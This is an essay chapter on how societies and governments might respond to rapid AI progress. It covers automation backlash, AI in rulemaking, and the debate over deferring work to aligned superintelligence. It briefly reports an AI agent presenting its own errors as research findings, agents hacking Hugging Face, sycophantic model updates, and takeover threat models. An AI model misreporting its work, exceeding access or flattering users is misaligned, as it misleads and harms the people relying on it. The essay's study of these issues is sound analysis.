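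These are untested opinions about the future. The Imagining the Digital Future Center invited more than 4,000 people and 386 answered, so those with strong views may be over-represented. Its *Research Methodology, Topline Findings and Acknowledgements* (2026) calls the survey "non-scientific". The centre also asked how many people would keep a sense of purpose, but left those answers out of its report.

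The experts' main advice was that institutions should act first, because individual grit would not be enough. Some better evidence for this than the percentages comes from a seven-year study of more than 700 men, which Cohen and colleagues describe. Stressful events predicted earlier death only among men with little emotional support. Governments can avoid policies that force people to leave their friends, such as making benefits conditional on moving to another city.

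### Threshing machines and riots

The best-documented violent reaction to a new machine began in Kent in August 1830. English farm workers had earned up to half their winter income by beating grain from its husks by hand, but horse-powered threshing machines made each worker about five times as productive. Over the following months, farm workers burned barns, attacked officials and broke machines in more than 3,000 incidents, often in the name of an imaginary leader, Captain Swing.

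Caprettini and Voth (2020), in *Rage against the Machines*, tested how much threshing machines contributed to the riots. They used newspaper advertisements and farming surveys to locate the machines, then compared 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 13.6% of parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1% of those with at least one.

That comparison could mislead, because farmers who feared trouble may have avoided buying machines. Caprettini and Voth therefore compared parishes by soil type. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which was harder to grow on England's heavy clay. Parishes with only heavy soil had about half as many machines as parishes with no heavy soil, and soil type was not linked to unrest before 1830. Once the machines arrived, parishes whose soil suited wheat had more riots, which is strong evidence that the machines helped cause the riots.

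The size of the effect is much less certain. A direct comparison of parishes links each extra machine to about 0.4 more riots, while the soil method gives about 6.5. The data contain roughly 600 machines, so the higher estimate would imply about 3,900 riots, some 900 more than the data record. The estimate is probably too high partly because the advertisements missed most machines. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those had advertised one, so each recorded machine represents several real ones.

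Other grievances mattered too. The harvest was poor, and news had come of revolutions in France and Belgium. The American Economic Association's *Kill the machines* (2020) stresses that the unrest was never just resistance to technology, and Voth compares it there to a wildfire.

The link between machines and riots was only a third as strong in parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work. It was stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which poor families kept animals. Caprettini and Voth treat both findings as suggestive. They note that later technologies mostly replaced workers gradually and created new skilled jobs, which may be why such riots have been rare since. AI that took over many kinds of work at once would remove the other jobs that kept parishes near manufacturing towns calmer.

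### Automation and voting

People in democracies can vote instead of rioting. In a 2021 paper in PNAS, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig studied 13 western European countries between 1999 and 2015 and found that people who were more exposed to robots gave more support to the radical right, even after allowing for attitudes to immigration and for foreign trade. Current jobs were a poor guide to exposure, because someone whose factory work had disappeared might now be driving a taxi. The researchers therefore estimated which occupation a person of that age, sex, education and region would probably have had before the robots came, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country was installing robots.

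Even a small effect of automation on voting can matter in a close election. Frey, Berger and Chen estimated in 2018 that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton in 2016 if exposure to robots had not grown in the preceding years. Donald Trump won those three states by fewer than 80,000 votes combined, so many other things could also have changed the result.

Voters often turn to right-wing populists even when others have lost more. Thomas Kurer used surveys that followed the same people over time in three rich democracies, and found that support for these populists came more from a sense of falling behind others than from actual poverty. Unrest could therefore start before mass unemployment does, and paying benefits only to people who have already lost their jobs may do little to prevent it.

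Radical-right parties campaign mainly against immigration and seldom against automation. Nicole Wu found that American workers at greater risk from automation were more likely to oppose free trade and to favour limits on immigration, which suggests that some blame foreigners for the effects of automation. In extreme conditions this kind of anger has helped to bring down democracies. *Climate of Hate* cites research finding that unemployed Germans tended to vote for the Nazis or the Communists in 1932, although another study found no such pattern in 1930. Germany's depression was far deeper than anything automation has yet caused.

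### Protest against AI companies

Much of what looks like opposition to AI is mainly caused by something else. In November 2025 voters in Georgia replaced two members of the commission that sets electricity prices, both by large margins, after a campaign in which data centres were a major issue. Power bills had risen sharply, but a good part of the increase paid for two nuclear reactors that had gone far over budget. In June 2025 people in Los Angeles burned several of Waymo's driverless taxis during protests about immigration raids.

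Local resistance to data centres is widespread. Data Center Watch, a project of the AI security company 10a Labs, counted $98 billion of American projects that opponents blocked or delayed in the second quarter of 2025. Most of that total came from delayed projects, which may still go ahead. Residents usually complain about water, noise, electricity prices and tax breaks, as they might about any large factory. These complaints would persist even if everyone liked AI, and a company can address many of them by paying for its own power supply.

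Strikes have been more directly about AI. Hollywood's writers went on strike for 148 days in 2023, partly over AI, and American video game performers struck for almost a year until mid-2025, mainly over digital copies of their voices and movements. Threats against AI companies have been much rarer than peaceful protest. In November 2025, OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay inside after an alleged threat from someone formerly linked to Stop AI, a protest group that says it is committed to nonviolence.

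### When does a backlash help?

| Episode | What opponents won | What limited it |
|---|---|---|
| Swing riots, 1830 | Many farmers raised wages or stopped using the machines | The army restored order, and courts passed 252 death sentences |
| European opposition to genetically modified crops | No new approvals from 1998 to 2004 | The halt covered useful and doubtful crops alike |
| Hollywood writers, 2023 | Studios may not make writers use AI | The contract lasted three years |
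| US dockworkers, 2024–25 | A 62% pay rise over six years and limits on automation | It covers only ports on the east and Gulf coasts |
| Tucson data centre, 2025 | The city refused to take in the site | The developer went on planning to build outside the city |

The writers and the dockworkers did best. They had a specific demand, an employer who could grant it, and work that nobody else could do at the time. A three-day strike by the dockworkers closed ports from Maine to Texas. Such bargains correct the course of change, since they share out the gains and leave the technology available. They may also favour people who are already well organised, and shoppers fund part of the dockworkers' pay rise.

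Broad bans are more likely when the public distrusts those in charge and has no narrower remedy to ask for. Europeans turned against genetically modified crops soon after the mad cow disease crisis, in which British ministers had wrongly assured them that beef was safe. In 2010 the European Commission summarized 25 years of research it had funded and concluded that such crops were no riskier in themselves than conventionally bred ones, but farmers in most of Europe still hardly grow them. In a decade of constant surprises, one false assurance about a dangerous product could lead the public to reject a whole field of safe ones.

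Scapegoating has a long history. Rahe and Arthur recall that after the Black Death killed perhaps a third of Europeans, survivors persecuted Jews. The modern voting studies show a much milder reaction, and most of the countries they cover are still stable democracies. The studies give good reason to expect more votes for radical parties if AI displaces many workers quickly, but little reason to think that rapid change by itself would destroy a democracy.

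Rapid change makes the helpful kind of backlash harder. Unions and campaigns take years to organise, and if technology moved ten times faster than it does now, a three-year union contract would have to cover 30 years' worth of change at today's pace. Workers whose jobs AI can already do would also have little leverage in a strike, because their employer would save money by using AI instead.

Even then, violence can win something, but often for people other than the rioters. An early version of *Rage Against the Machines* reported that invention and the use of new technology slowed for decades in the areas that had rioted, but the published article does not include this claim. The riots also helped persuade Parliament to pass the Reform Act of 1832, which gave the vote to many middle-class men, but most farm labourers could not vote until 1884. Two years after the Act, the new Parliament made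 poor relief harsher.

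## Could AI help governments keep up?

Governments, like unions, take a long time to organise a response. AI could do much of their paperwork in hours, but it can't consent on the public's behalf. The table uses invented numbers of months to show what that might mean for a new rule that now takes four years, about the average for an American federal rule.

| Step | What AI could do | What would stay slow | Months now | Months with AI |
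|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing a problem | Scan research and incident reports | Someone has to report what happened | 6 | 1 |
| Forecasting | Estimate the effects of each option | Some data does not exist yet | 6 | 1 |
| Drafting | Write the text and check it against existing law | Officials have to choose the aim | 8 | 1 |
| Consulting | Sort and summarise the responses | People need time to hear of the plan and reply | 6 | 3 |
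| Deciding | Prepare briefings and suggest compromises | Ministers or legislators have to agree | 6 | 4 |
| Carrying out | Process forms and answer questions | Staff need training, and firms need time to comply | 12 | 8 |
| Reviewing | Track results continuously | Effects take time to appear | 4 | 3 |

The total falls from 48 months to 21, so the government decides a little over twice as fast. Making the first three steps instant would save only three more months. If technology moved ten times faster than now, those 21 months would still bring as much change as more than 17 years at today's pace.

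Some of the remaining time could be cut, but some of it gives the decision its authority. A minister who signs an order has to answer for it in parliament and in court. Agencies increasingly use AI to write and interpret policy, but *The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) points out that the legal standards for delegating power, giving reasons and reviewing decisions still assume human officials. AI can write plausible reasons for a decision in seconds, but they may not be the official's actual reasons.

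### Sorting the public's answers

When a commission reviewing the water industry received more than 50,000 responses to its consultation in 2025, a UK government AI tool called Consult sorted them by theme in about two hours, at a cost of £240. Experts spent 22 hours checking the results, according to the government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*. The tool did not shorten the eight weeks the public had to respond, a period set out in the Independent Water Commission's *Call for Evidence* (2025).

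The government stresses that Consult agreed with at least one of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other only 55% of the time. This comparison favours the tool, which had two chances to find a match. A fairer measure is the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is lower when themes are missed or wrongly assigned. Consult still did slightly better on this measure, scoring 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, while the groups scored 0.74 against each other.

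Twenty-two hours is less than two seconds per response, so the experts can't have read them all. That is fine for counting common complaints, but it could miss the one engineer who has spotted a fatal flaw. Officials read the responses from important organisations separately, which reduces this risk, but they could still miss an engineer who writes in alone.

AI also makes it cheaper to flood a public consultation with fake comments. In 2017 the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its internet rules, and New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A tool that sorts comments by theme would have grouped the fake comments with the real ones.

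### Can a machine find common ground?

AI might also help people agree. The best-known trial used the Habermas Machine, a Google DeepMind system. *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (Tessler, Bakker and colleagues, 2024) tested it with 5,734 British adults, mostly in groups of five. Each member privately wrote a short opinion on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16. One language model then drafted many statements of the group's common ground, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. Members ranked the leading drafts and criticised the winner, which the system then revised. Each question took about 15 minutes.

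In 75 groups, members compared the machine's statement with one by a human mediator, who could earn a bonus for writing the preferred statement. They chose the machine's 56% of the time. In the main experiments, the larger side's lead over the smaller grew by about eight percentage points after discussion, but it did not grow among people who only read one another's opinions. Minority opinions made up 29% of the total. Their weight in the first statements was also 29%, and it rose to 36% after members' criticisms.

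The human mediators had some training but were not professionals, and nobody had to live with the outcome. The machine did not check facts, so a misinformed group could get a well-written but inaccurate statement. In a separate trial with 200 people chosen to represent the British population, support for reducing the number of prisoners rose from 60% to 75%, but opinions on Brexit did not change. New technologies may be easier to discuss than Brexit, at least until parties and companies take sides.

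*Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* (Tessler, Evans and colleagues, 2026) considers whether such a system could serve very large groups. Democracies struggle to involve many people, give them equal influence and let them think carefully, all at once. One person would need about four and a half hours to read a thousand opinions of 65 words each. AI could read them in seconds and show everyone a single paragraph, but a participant who wanted to check that the paragraph was fair would still have to read all the opinions.

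People also still have to write, read and come back for the next round. *Habermolt* (2026) therefore explores letting AI representatives deliberate on people's behalf. That would save time, but people may feel less bound by an agreement that their software reached. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) also reports an objection from a critic, Volpe, that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with the freedom to argue, which is what makes deliberation valuable.

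### Forecasting what a policy will do

AI forecasters are probably now close to the best human ones. ForecastBench, a test run by the Forecasting Research Institute, scores predictions by the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always says 50% scores 0.25. In October 2025, superforecasters scored 0.081 and the best AI model 0.101. The institute extrapolated the trend and expected AI to catch up around late 2026, with a plausible range from December 2025 to January 2028.

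Even a model that matched superforecasters on test questions would be less useful to a minister than its scores suggest. Most test questions are about near-term events that resemble past ones. A minister wants to know what would happen under each of several policies, but the government will try only one, so nobody can check the forecasts for the others. Cheap forecasts are most useful as warnings, for example that a danger officials had expected in ten years might arrive in two.

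### Writing and deleting rules in Washington

American agencies have begun using AI in rulemaking. In early 2026 the Department of Transportation, whose rules cover the safety of cars and aircraft, planned to draft regulations with Google's Gemini. Undark (2026) reports that the department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, wanted to go from an idea to a draft ready for White House review in 30 days and said the writing should take no more than 20 minutes. He told colleagues, "We want good enough," according to meeting notes seen by ProPublica.

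That April, the US Department of Transportation (2026) published procedures in which it credited its best work partly to "robust public input". Fast drafting could leave more time for comments, so it need not conflict with this. But Zerzan also spoke of "flooding the zone", and a safety group that can study ten proposals a year could not study most of them if it received a hundred.

The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump created in 2025 to shrink the government, planned to use an AI tool to examine 200,000 regulations and help eliminate 100,000 of them by January 2026, according to News Sniffer's *Doge reportedly using AI tool to create ‘delete list’ of federal regulations*. *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*, by Thubron, describes an early report which found that the tool misread the law. Even if the tool were right 95% of the time, 5,000 of the 100,000 deletions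 would be mistakes.

The housing department (HUD) used a version called SweetREX. Staff still reviewed its recommendations, but a presentation described eliminating a rule as "the default case", according to FedScoop. With that default, a rule is eliminated if a tired reviewer does nothing. The reviewer guide for HUD's *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool* (2026) focused on deletions and told staff to make major revisions elsewhere.

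DOGE claimed that its tool would save 93% of the working hours. But when Notice & Comment, a blog on regulation, looked back at the plan, the expected wave of deletions had not appeared. One likely reason is that American agencies must usually follow the same public procedure to repeal a rule as to make one, so faster drafting shortens only part of the process.

### Why officials may fall further behind

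Companies can adopt a new AI model within days of its release, while a government agency may first have to find the money, compare suppliers, pass a security review and connect the model to decades-old computers. Vaintrob (2025), in *The AI Adoption Gap*, expects this gap in speed to grow. The US government has too few technical experts, and much of its data is secret, scattered or still on paper. Officials also have little reason to take risks, because they get blamed when a new tool fails but gain little when it saves money.

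Companies that adopt AI early gain money and experience that help them adopt the next version. Even if a government agency's delay in adopting AI stayed constant, it would matter more as progress sped up. If the agency always used AI that was two years old, and progress became ten times faster, its AI would be behind by as much progress as now takes 20 years.

It is unclear whether the gap has widened since Vaintrob wrote. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) finds that federal adoption has sped up in recent years, though a few large agencies account for much of the use. But companies have sped up their adoption too. Brookings recommends more AI training for staff. It also recommends that agencies be more open about how they use AI, because public distrust can hold adoption back.

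Vaintrob's best argument for starting early is that agencies may otherwise have to adopt AI during a crisis, with less time to test it and less power to bargain with suppliers. Vaintrob suggests preparing emergency teams and tools outside government. In a comment on *The AI Adoption Gap*, a reader objects that such tools would still need approval, procurement and training, which is a good reason to complete those steps beforehand.

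### How much can officials hand over today?

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, tested whether AI could do the jobs of Epoch's own staff. Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that Epoch gave six models 11 realistic tasks in October 2026, such as designing graphics and drafting short articles. The two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In November, Hong (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None of them met Epoch's standard for employees on any task.

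Some of the mistakes would be dangerous in government. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra set such a tight limit on the length of other models' answers that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about those models. A rushed official could easily pass such a finding on to a minister.

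Epoch is one small organisation with high standards, and officials make mistakes too. The models did much better on well-defined tasks. Epoch removed basic chart-making from the test because AI could usually do it on the first attempt, and now partly automates it. Governments can therefore already delegate sorting, searching and first drafts to AI if someone who knows the subject checks the results. They can't yet safely rely on it to judge which findings matter, which is the kind of work an overloaded ministry would most like to hand over.

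### Wrong advice, flattering advice and too few suppliers

Human checks fail when people trust the AI too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists read breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The most experienced radiologists were right about 82% of the time when the suggestion was correct, but only about 46% of the time when it was wrong. An agency could ask officials to record their own view before seeing the AI's, and plant occasional errors to see who catches them, though both precautions use up some of the time the AI saves.

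Automation can also multiply mistakes. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme, which used simple income averaging rather than modern AI, increased welfare debt checks from about 20,000 a year to 20,000 a week, largely by removing human work. The method was unlawful, and in 2020 the government agreed to refund about A$721 million.

Flattery from an AI adviser can be hard to notice because it is pleasant. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made its GPT-4o model flatter users too much. AI can also write a 50-page justification for a minister's plan in a morning, which few human flatterers could do. One precaution is to have separate models argue for and against a plan without telling either which side the minister prefers.

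Officials may also come to depend on the companies they are supposed to regulate. The British government built its own assistant, Redbox, which 5,330 officials used at its peak. It stopped developing Redbox after technology companies began offering similar tools, often as part of software deals it already had. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic offered US agencies a year's use of their chatbots for $1, which made them easy to buy but could make it hard to switch later.

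Vaintrob proposes keeping technical experts in government and separating the people who buy AI from those who regulate it. As a backup, a government could also run an open-weight model, which anyone can download, on its own computers. Mantell and Stewart put the best open-weight model six or seven months behind the leading models in cybersecurity. That lag is tolerable now, but it could mean a large gap in capability during an intelligence explosion.

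### Officials who can say no

In 1972 the White House gave Johnnie Walters, the head of the American tax service, a list of President Nixon's political opponents to investigate. Walters locked it in a safe and did nothing. An obedient AI would have started the investigations. Chan and colleagues warn that automating the main functions of a state, like automating an army, removes people who might refuse such orders.

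In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose designing AI agents, especially those that work for the government, to refuse illegal orders. They fear that officials could otherwise use "AI henchmen", loyal systems that break the law for whoever directs them. Under their proposal, the law would give AI agents duties without having to treat them as legal persons with rights.

This would have stopped an order like Nixon's only if the AI recognised it as illegal. Many orders fall into disputed areas of law, and a president can ask government lawyers for an opinion that an order is legal. An AI that always accepted these opinions would offer little protection, but one that waited for a court ruling could be useless in an emergency. It might pause only when the harm would be serious and hard to reverse, and alert a judge or a legislative committee at once.

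An AI can obey the law without having a conscience. On 9 November 1989 Harald Jäger, an officer at a Berlin Wall checkpoint, opened the gate to a growing crowd without authorisation. A machine that followed East German law would presumably have kept it closed. Governments that automate policing or tax collection should therefore build AI that can refuse orders, and also keep some people who have the power to stop the system.

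### Tools for everyone else

If ministries had good AI but legislatures and courts did not, ministries would gain power over the bodies that check them. Vaintrob suggests systems that report waste and corruption to congressional committees, and tools that quickly check whether a proposed law conflicts with existing ones. With such tools, Representative Greene could have learned within minutes of the AI clause in the thousand-page budget bill she voted for. Courts could order agencies to hand over the instructions they gave an AI as well as the rule it drafted.

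Giving legislatures and the executive equal access to AI would not fully restore the balance between them. A ministry can act as soon as its analysis is ready, while legislators still have to win a vote, so the same AI may help the executive more. Legislatures may also need to get their AI from different suppliers than the executive does, or both could get the same wrong answer.

Citizens could check some of the work. If governments published consultation responses with personal details removed, outsiders could sort them again with another model and challenge any large difference between the two sets of results. Sorting 50,000 responses costs £240, which a local newspaper or campaign group could afford.

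## Could the rest be left to aligned superintelligence?

Some people who expect superintelligence would leave it far more than sorting consultation responses. They think only alignment deserves serious work now, because a superintelligence that pursued the goals people intended could handle everything else. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* presents this case for deferral as a dilemma, and then argues against it:

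1. Superintelligence will be either misaligned or aligned.
2. If it is misaligned, it will take over, and no other preparation will have mattered.
3. If it is aligned, people can use it to solve their other problems.
4. Either way, preparing now for anything except misalignment achieves nothing.

Some kinds of work can reasonably be left to aligned superintelligence. Suppose 100 researchers spend five years on a problem, doing 500 years of work between them. A million AI researchers of equal ability could repeat that work in under five hours, if they could divide it up perfectly. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of searching for new drugs by hand. If AI will soon do this much better, searching now helps only the patients who need a drug before then. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that deferral is right in many cases, but not all.

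### What if the AI is misaligned?

Misalignment does not always lead to a takeover. The OpenAI agents that hacked into Hugging Face in July 2026 did something their developers had not intended, but people stopped them and studied what happened. The dilemma therefore has to assume both that a superintelligence would be misaligned in ways that matter and that nobody could contain it.

Even then, preparation other than alignment research could affect whether a takeover happens. For example, an agreement that slows a race between two countries gives alignment researchers more time.

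Preparation might also affect what happens after a takeover. Lukas Finnveden's *Project Ideas for Making Transformative AI Go Well* (Forethought, 2024), a list of work outside alignment, includes backup plans for misaligned AI. The idea is to find traits that developers can easily influence, so that an AI they failed to align would at least have a better character. This may not work, because developers who can't give an AI the goals they want may not be able to make it merciful either. But mercy could be easier to instill than full obedience, and few people have looked into it.

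### What might an aligned AI leave unsolved?

An aligned AI does what its developers or users intend, so it solves the problems they want solved. If a small group used AI to seize a country before superintelligence existed, that group would probably control the superintelligence too, so citizens could not use it to restore democracy.

Some opportunities will also close before superintelligence arrives. Governments are now setting norms and laws for autonomous weapons, which could affect how many armed drones they build later. Superintelligence could draft a better treaty in seconds, but by then some countries might already have large drone armies and not want to give them up.

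Other preparations take years, however good the advice. A US president serves for four years. If the decisive period lasted one year and could begin at any time, there would be a three-in-four chance that no scheduled change of president fell within it. In that case, voters would have chosen the president before they knew what the job involved. Officials also need time to learn enough to judge what an AI adviser tells them.

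Leaders would also have to want good advice. They can already consult impartial experts, but MacAskill and Moorhouse observe that leaders often choose advisers for loyalty, personal acquaintance or shared ideology. Government agencies are also slow to adopt AI. It is unclear whether superintelligent advice would be available to everyone or only to a few company heads and politicians.

Some early work would make it easier to defer other decisions. For example, a temporary ban on sending probes beyond the Solar System would let people consult superintelligence before deciding who may settle other stars. Getting useful AI advice a few months sooner could also help. If the research done by AI grows 25-fold a year, a three-month head start means about 2.2 times as much research on any given date. But work that sped up AI in general would also bring the dangers sooner, and Moorhouse has said he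 does not want people to speed up frontier AI progress in the broad sense.

MacAskill and Moorhouse's weakest assumption is that early rules would last. The Outer Space Treaty has lasted partly because nobody has yet had much to gain by claiming an asteroid. A country whose technology was a century ahead of everyone else's could ignore a rule agreed in 2026. Early agreements are therefore most useful when other countries can detect a violation and still have the power to respond.

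MacAskill and Moorhouse concede that preparing now for technologies that would arrive late, such as nanotechnology, has limited value. They would still like a few people to become experts in these technologies, which could affect other problems.

### Sharing power before anyone has won

Deferring agreements to share power is especially harmful. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it reached superintelligence first. Both have a reason to agree while neither knows who will win.

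If a country values a share $s$ of the world's power and resources at $\sqrt{s}$, the first fifth is worth much more to it than the last fifth. A country with a 20% chance of getting everything would therefore prefer a guaranteed 20%, which is worth about 0.45 to it rather than 0.20. A country with an 80% chance would also prefer a guaranteed 80%, which is worth about 0.89 rather than 0.80.

A country with a chance $q$ of winning should accept any guaranteed share larger than $q^2$. This gives the range of possible deals:

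| Favourite's chance of winning | Most it would give up | Least its rival would accept |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 75% | 25% |
| 80% | 36% | 4% |
| 95% | About 10% | About 0.3% |
| 99% | About 2% | 0.01% |
| 100% | Nothing | Nothing |

The favourite's best offer shrinks quickly as the result becomes clearer. Once it has won, giving away 20% would gain it nothing and reduce the value of what it has from 1 to 0.89.

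The calculation also shows why the two sides might fail to agree in time. If each thinks it has an 80% chance of winning, each will demand at least 64%, so their demands will total at least 128%. The result also depends on the shape of the curve. A leader who valued each extra 1% equally would gain nothing from the deal, and one who wanted to dominate would prefer to gamble.

Enforcement is a bigger problem. Breaking the promise would gain the winner only about 0.11 in this example, so a modest penalty would deter it, but there might be nobody left who could impose one. When Ukraine agreed in 1994 to give up the nuclear weapons on its territory, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders, but Russia seized Crimea 20 years later.

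Companies have changed such promises too. In 2019 OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, with anything above that going to its non-profit parent. It dropped the cap when it restructured in 2025, although the non-profit received about a quarter of the company. Transferring ownership in advance is safer than promising to share later. Anthropic recently contributed 5% of its stock to a public benefit fund, as Mowshowitz notes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026). Courts can protect that stake only while they still have power over the company.

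MacAskill and Moorhouse call credible commitments to share power "very challenging" and hope that AI will help to verify them. They also propose an arrangement that relies less on trust: spreading data centres and the essential parts of the chip supply chain across several democratic countries, so that a country that breaks its word can lose access to some of what it needs. This would not protect China, but it might stop one democracy from dominating the others. It works only if the leading country cannot quickly replace what the others supply.

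### How uncertain is alignment?

The case for other preparation is weaker if misaligned AI will probably take over anyway. Evidence about present models doesn't settle how likely that is. In its *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to have severe, pervasive misalignment that it had not noticed. It also said it could be wrong if the models had stronger hidden abilities than it believed, if they realised more often that they were being tested, or if their behaviour changed suddenly as they grew larger.

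Three researchers at METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, checked this part of the report. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) thought that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment was probably low as of July, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less weight to the company's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

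The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but the reviewers say that Anthropic removed nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions.

The limited ability of present AI systems is a poor reason for confidence in superintelligence, which by definition would not share that limit. It may not reassure people about present systems for long either. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed an early warning threshold.

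Nobody yet knows how to check whether a model is aligned, so a company could have a safe model and be unable to prove it. None of this shows that alignment will fail.

### How much work should go to other problems?

People who choose between causes often compare their importance, tractability and neglectedness. Importance is how much good it would do to solve the whole problem. Tractability is how much of the problem a given percentage increase in effort would solve. Neglectedness is the percentage that one more person adds to the effort, which is 2% in a field of 50 people but only 0.1% in a field of 1,000.

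Few good counts exist of the people working on these problems. Stephen McAleese estimated in 2025 that about 600 people worked full-time on technical AI safety and about 500 on governance and other non-technical work. Early that year, the funder Open Philanthropy planned to spend about $40 million on a single round of grants for technical safety research. The field of digital minds was much smaller. Anthropic hired its first AI welfare researcher only in 2024, and MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that almost nobody had tried to work out what legal protection for digital people could look like. These figures are old for such a fast-growing field, and the categories overlap, since some governance researchers work on preventing takeover.

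Suppose misaligned AI takes over with probability $p$, and the future is then worth nothing. If it is otherwise worth $V$, its expected value is

$$(1-p)\,V$$

Work on preventing takeover lowers $p$, and work on other problems raises $V$. A gain in $V$ matters only if there is no takeover, so the value of work on other problems is proportional to $1-p$. Raising $p$ from 0.2 to 0.9 reduces that value by seven-eighths.

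The table compares the effects of adding one team in each area, with $V$ at 100. In the first two rows, a team working on takeover lowers $p$ by 0.1 percentage points. A team working on other problems raises $V$ by 0.2.

| Situation | Gain from work on takeover | Gain from other work |
|---|---|---|
| $p$ = 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| $p$ = 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| $p$ = 0.9, and each team lowers $p$ by only a tenth as much | 0.01 | 0.02 |

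A high probability of takeover therefore doesn't settle the question. One more team could do a lot of good if takeover is likely because companies are careless about precautions that would work, but it might achieve very little if takeover is likely because alignment is nearly impossible. It also matters how much of the other work superintelligence would later redo very quickly.

Estimates of $p$ vary widely. In a 2023 survey by Katja Grace and colleagues, about half of the AI researchers who answered gave at least a 10% chance that loss of control over AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect near-certain disaster if anyone builds superintelligence with methods like today's. They argue that training produces AI with goals that nobody chose or can read, and that people would get no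 second try if a superintelligence escaped their control.

If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, rules for asteroid mining can wait. But they mainly recommend an international halt, because they don't expect alignment research to succeed in time. A halt would require treaties, inspections and some trust between rivals. Their argument is a strong reason to put preventing takeover first, but it does not support working only on alignment.

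One reader of MacAskill and Moorhouse's paper, who put the chance of takeover at about 90%, made a similar objection and called for a moratorium. Moorhouse replied that he thought people would more likely than not avoid a full takeover, but conceded that the paper perhaps should have said more about pausing. MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he recommends slowing the intelligence explosion.

Moorhouse also compared someone who puts the risk of takeover at 60% with someone who puts it at 1%. If a given effort removes the same fraction of the risk in both cases, the first person should consider work on takeover 60 times as important as the second person does. The first person should consider other work about 0.4 times as important, so it keeps much of its value. But this is less reassuring when the number of researchers is limited, because choosing between the two kinds of work depends on their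 relative importance, which differs by a factor of about 150 between the two people.

Finnveden argues for a wider agenda by proposing specific projects, including norms for how countries and laboratories should behave if an intelligence explosion seems possible, laws against harmful persuasion by AI, and detailed plans for what companies could do for digital minds. Most of these would be useful even if everyone knew that AI would be aligned. But some could backfire. Forethought's *Project Ideas* on governance suggests explaining publicly why explosive growth may be likely and dangerous, but warns that a persuasive case could make people race to achieve it first.

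Each extra person usually adds less as a field grows, so putting everyone on one problem rarely makes sense. Suppose doubling the number of people would solve the same fraction of the problem in either area, and failure in either would be equally bad. The best share of researchers for the other problems is then roughly $1-p$, or 80% at $p$ = 0.2 and 10% at $p$ = 0.9. If failure on the other problems would be only half as bad as a takeover, the shares fall to about 67% and 5%.

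Even 5% of McAleese's 1,100 people would be 55, which is a lot for a subject that almost nobody had studied. Researchers also have different strengths. MacAskill says he chose this work partly because it suits his background in ethics and philosophy, and he might add much less to an alignment lab.

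## What can be prepared in advance?

People who work on problems other than alignment still have to choose what to prepare, because nobody can get ready for everything. A preparation is a good candidate if it:

- takes longer to set up than any warning is likely to last
- costs little if nobody ever needs it
- helps in many possible futures
- can start without a fresh political debate

Preparing for an unlikely event can pay, as insurance does. Let $p$ be the chance of an intelligence explosion, $q$ the chance that the preparation would then work, and $B$ the damage it would prevent. If it costs $C$ and brings everyday benefits $E$ in any case, it is worthwhile when

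$$p\,q\,B + E > C$$

Suppose $p$ is 5%, $q$ is 20% and the preparation costs $2 billion. If it has no everyday benefits, it has to prevent more than $200 billion of damage to be worthwhile. That is less than a tenth of the cost of the American pandemic relief law of March 2020. If it brings $1.5 billion of everyday benefits, the threshold falls to $50 billion. A $500 billion measure with no everyday benefits would have to prevent more than $50 trillion of damage, nearly half of a year's world output.

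The table applies the criteria to the main proposals. The times are rough judgements.

| Preparation | Time to set up | Use without an explosion | Does it exist in late 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reporting on automated research | A year or more | Shows how fast AI is changing | Mostly voluntary |
| Agreed triggers | Months, once people agree | Little | Only inside companies |
| Emergency plans and exercises | Months | Help in cyberattacks and other crises | Mostly private exercises |
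| Laws drafted in advance | Months | Some, in other emergencies | For pandemics more than for AI |
| Automatic income support | Years, where computer systems are old | Helps in any recession | In a limited form |
| Trained and cleared officials | Years | Improve ordinary regulation | On a small scale |
| Wide access to AI and chips | Years, for new factories | More competition and research | Partly |

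### Reporting from inside the companies

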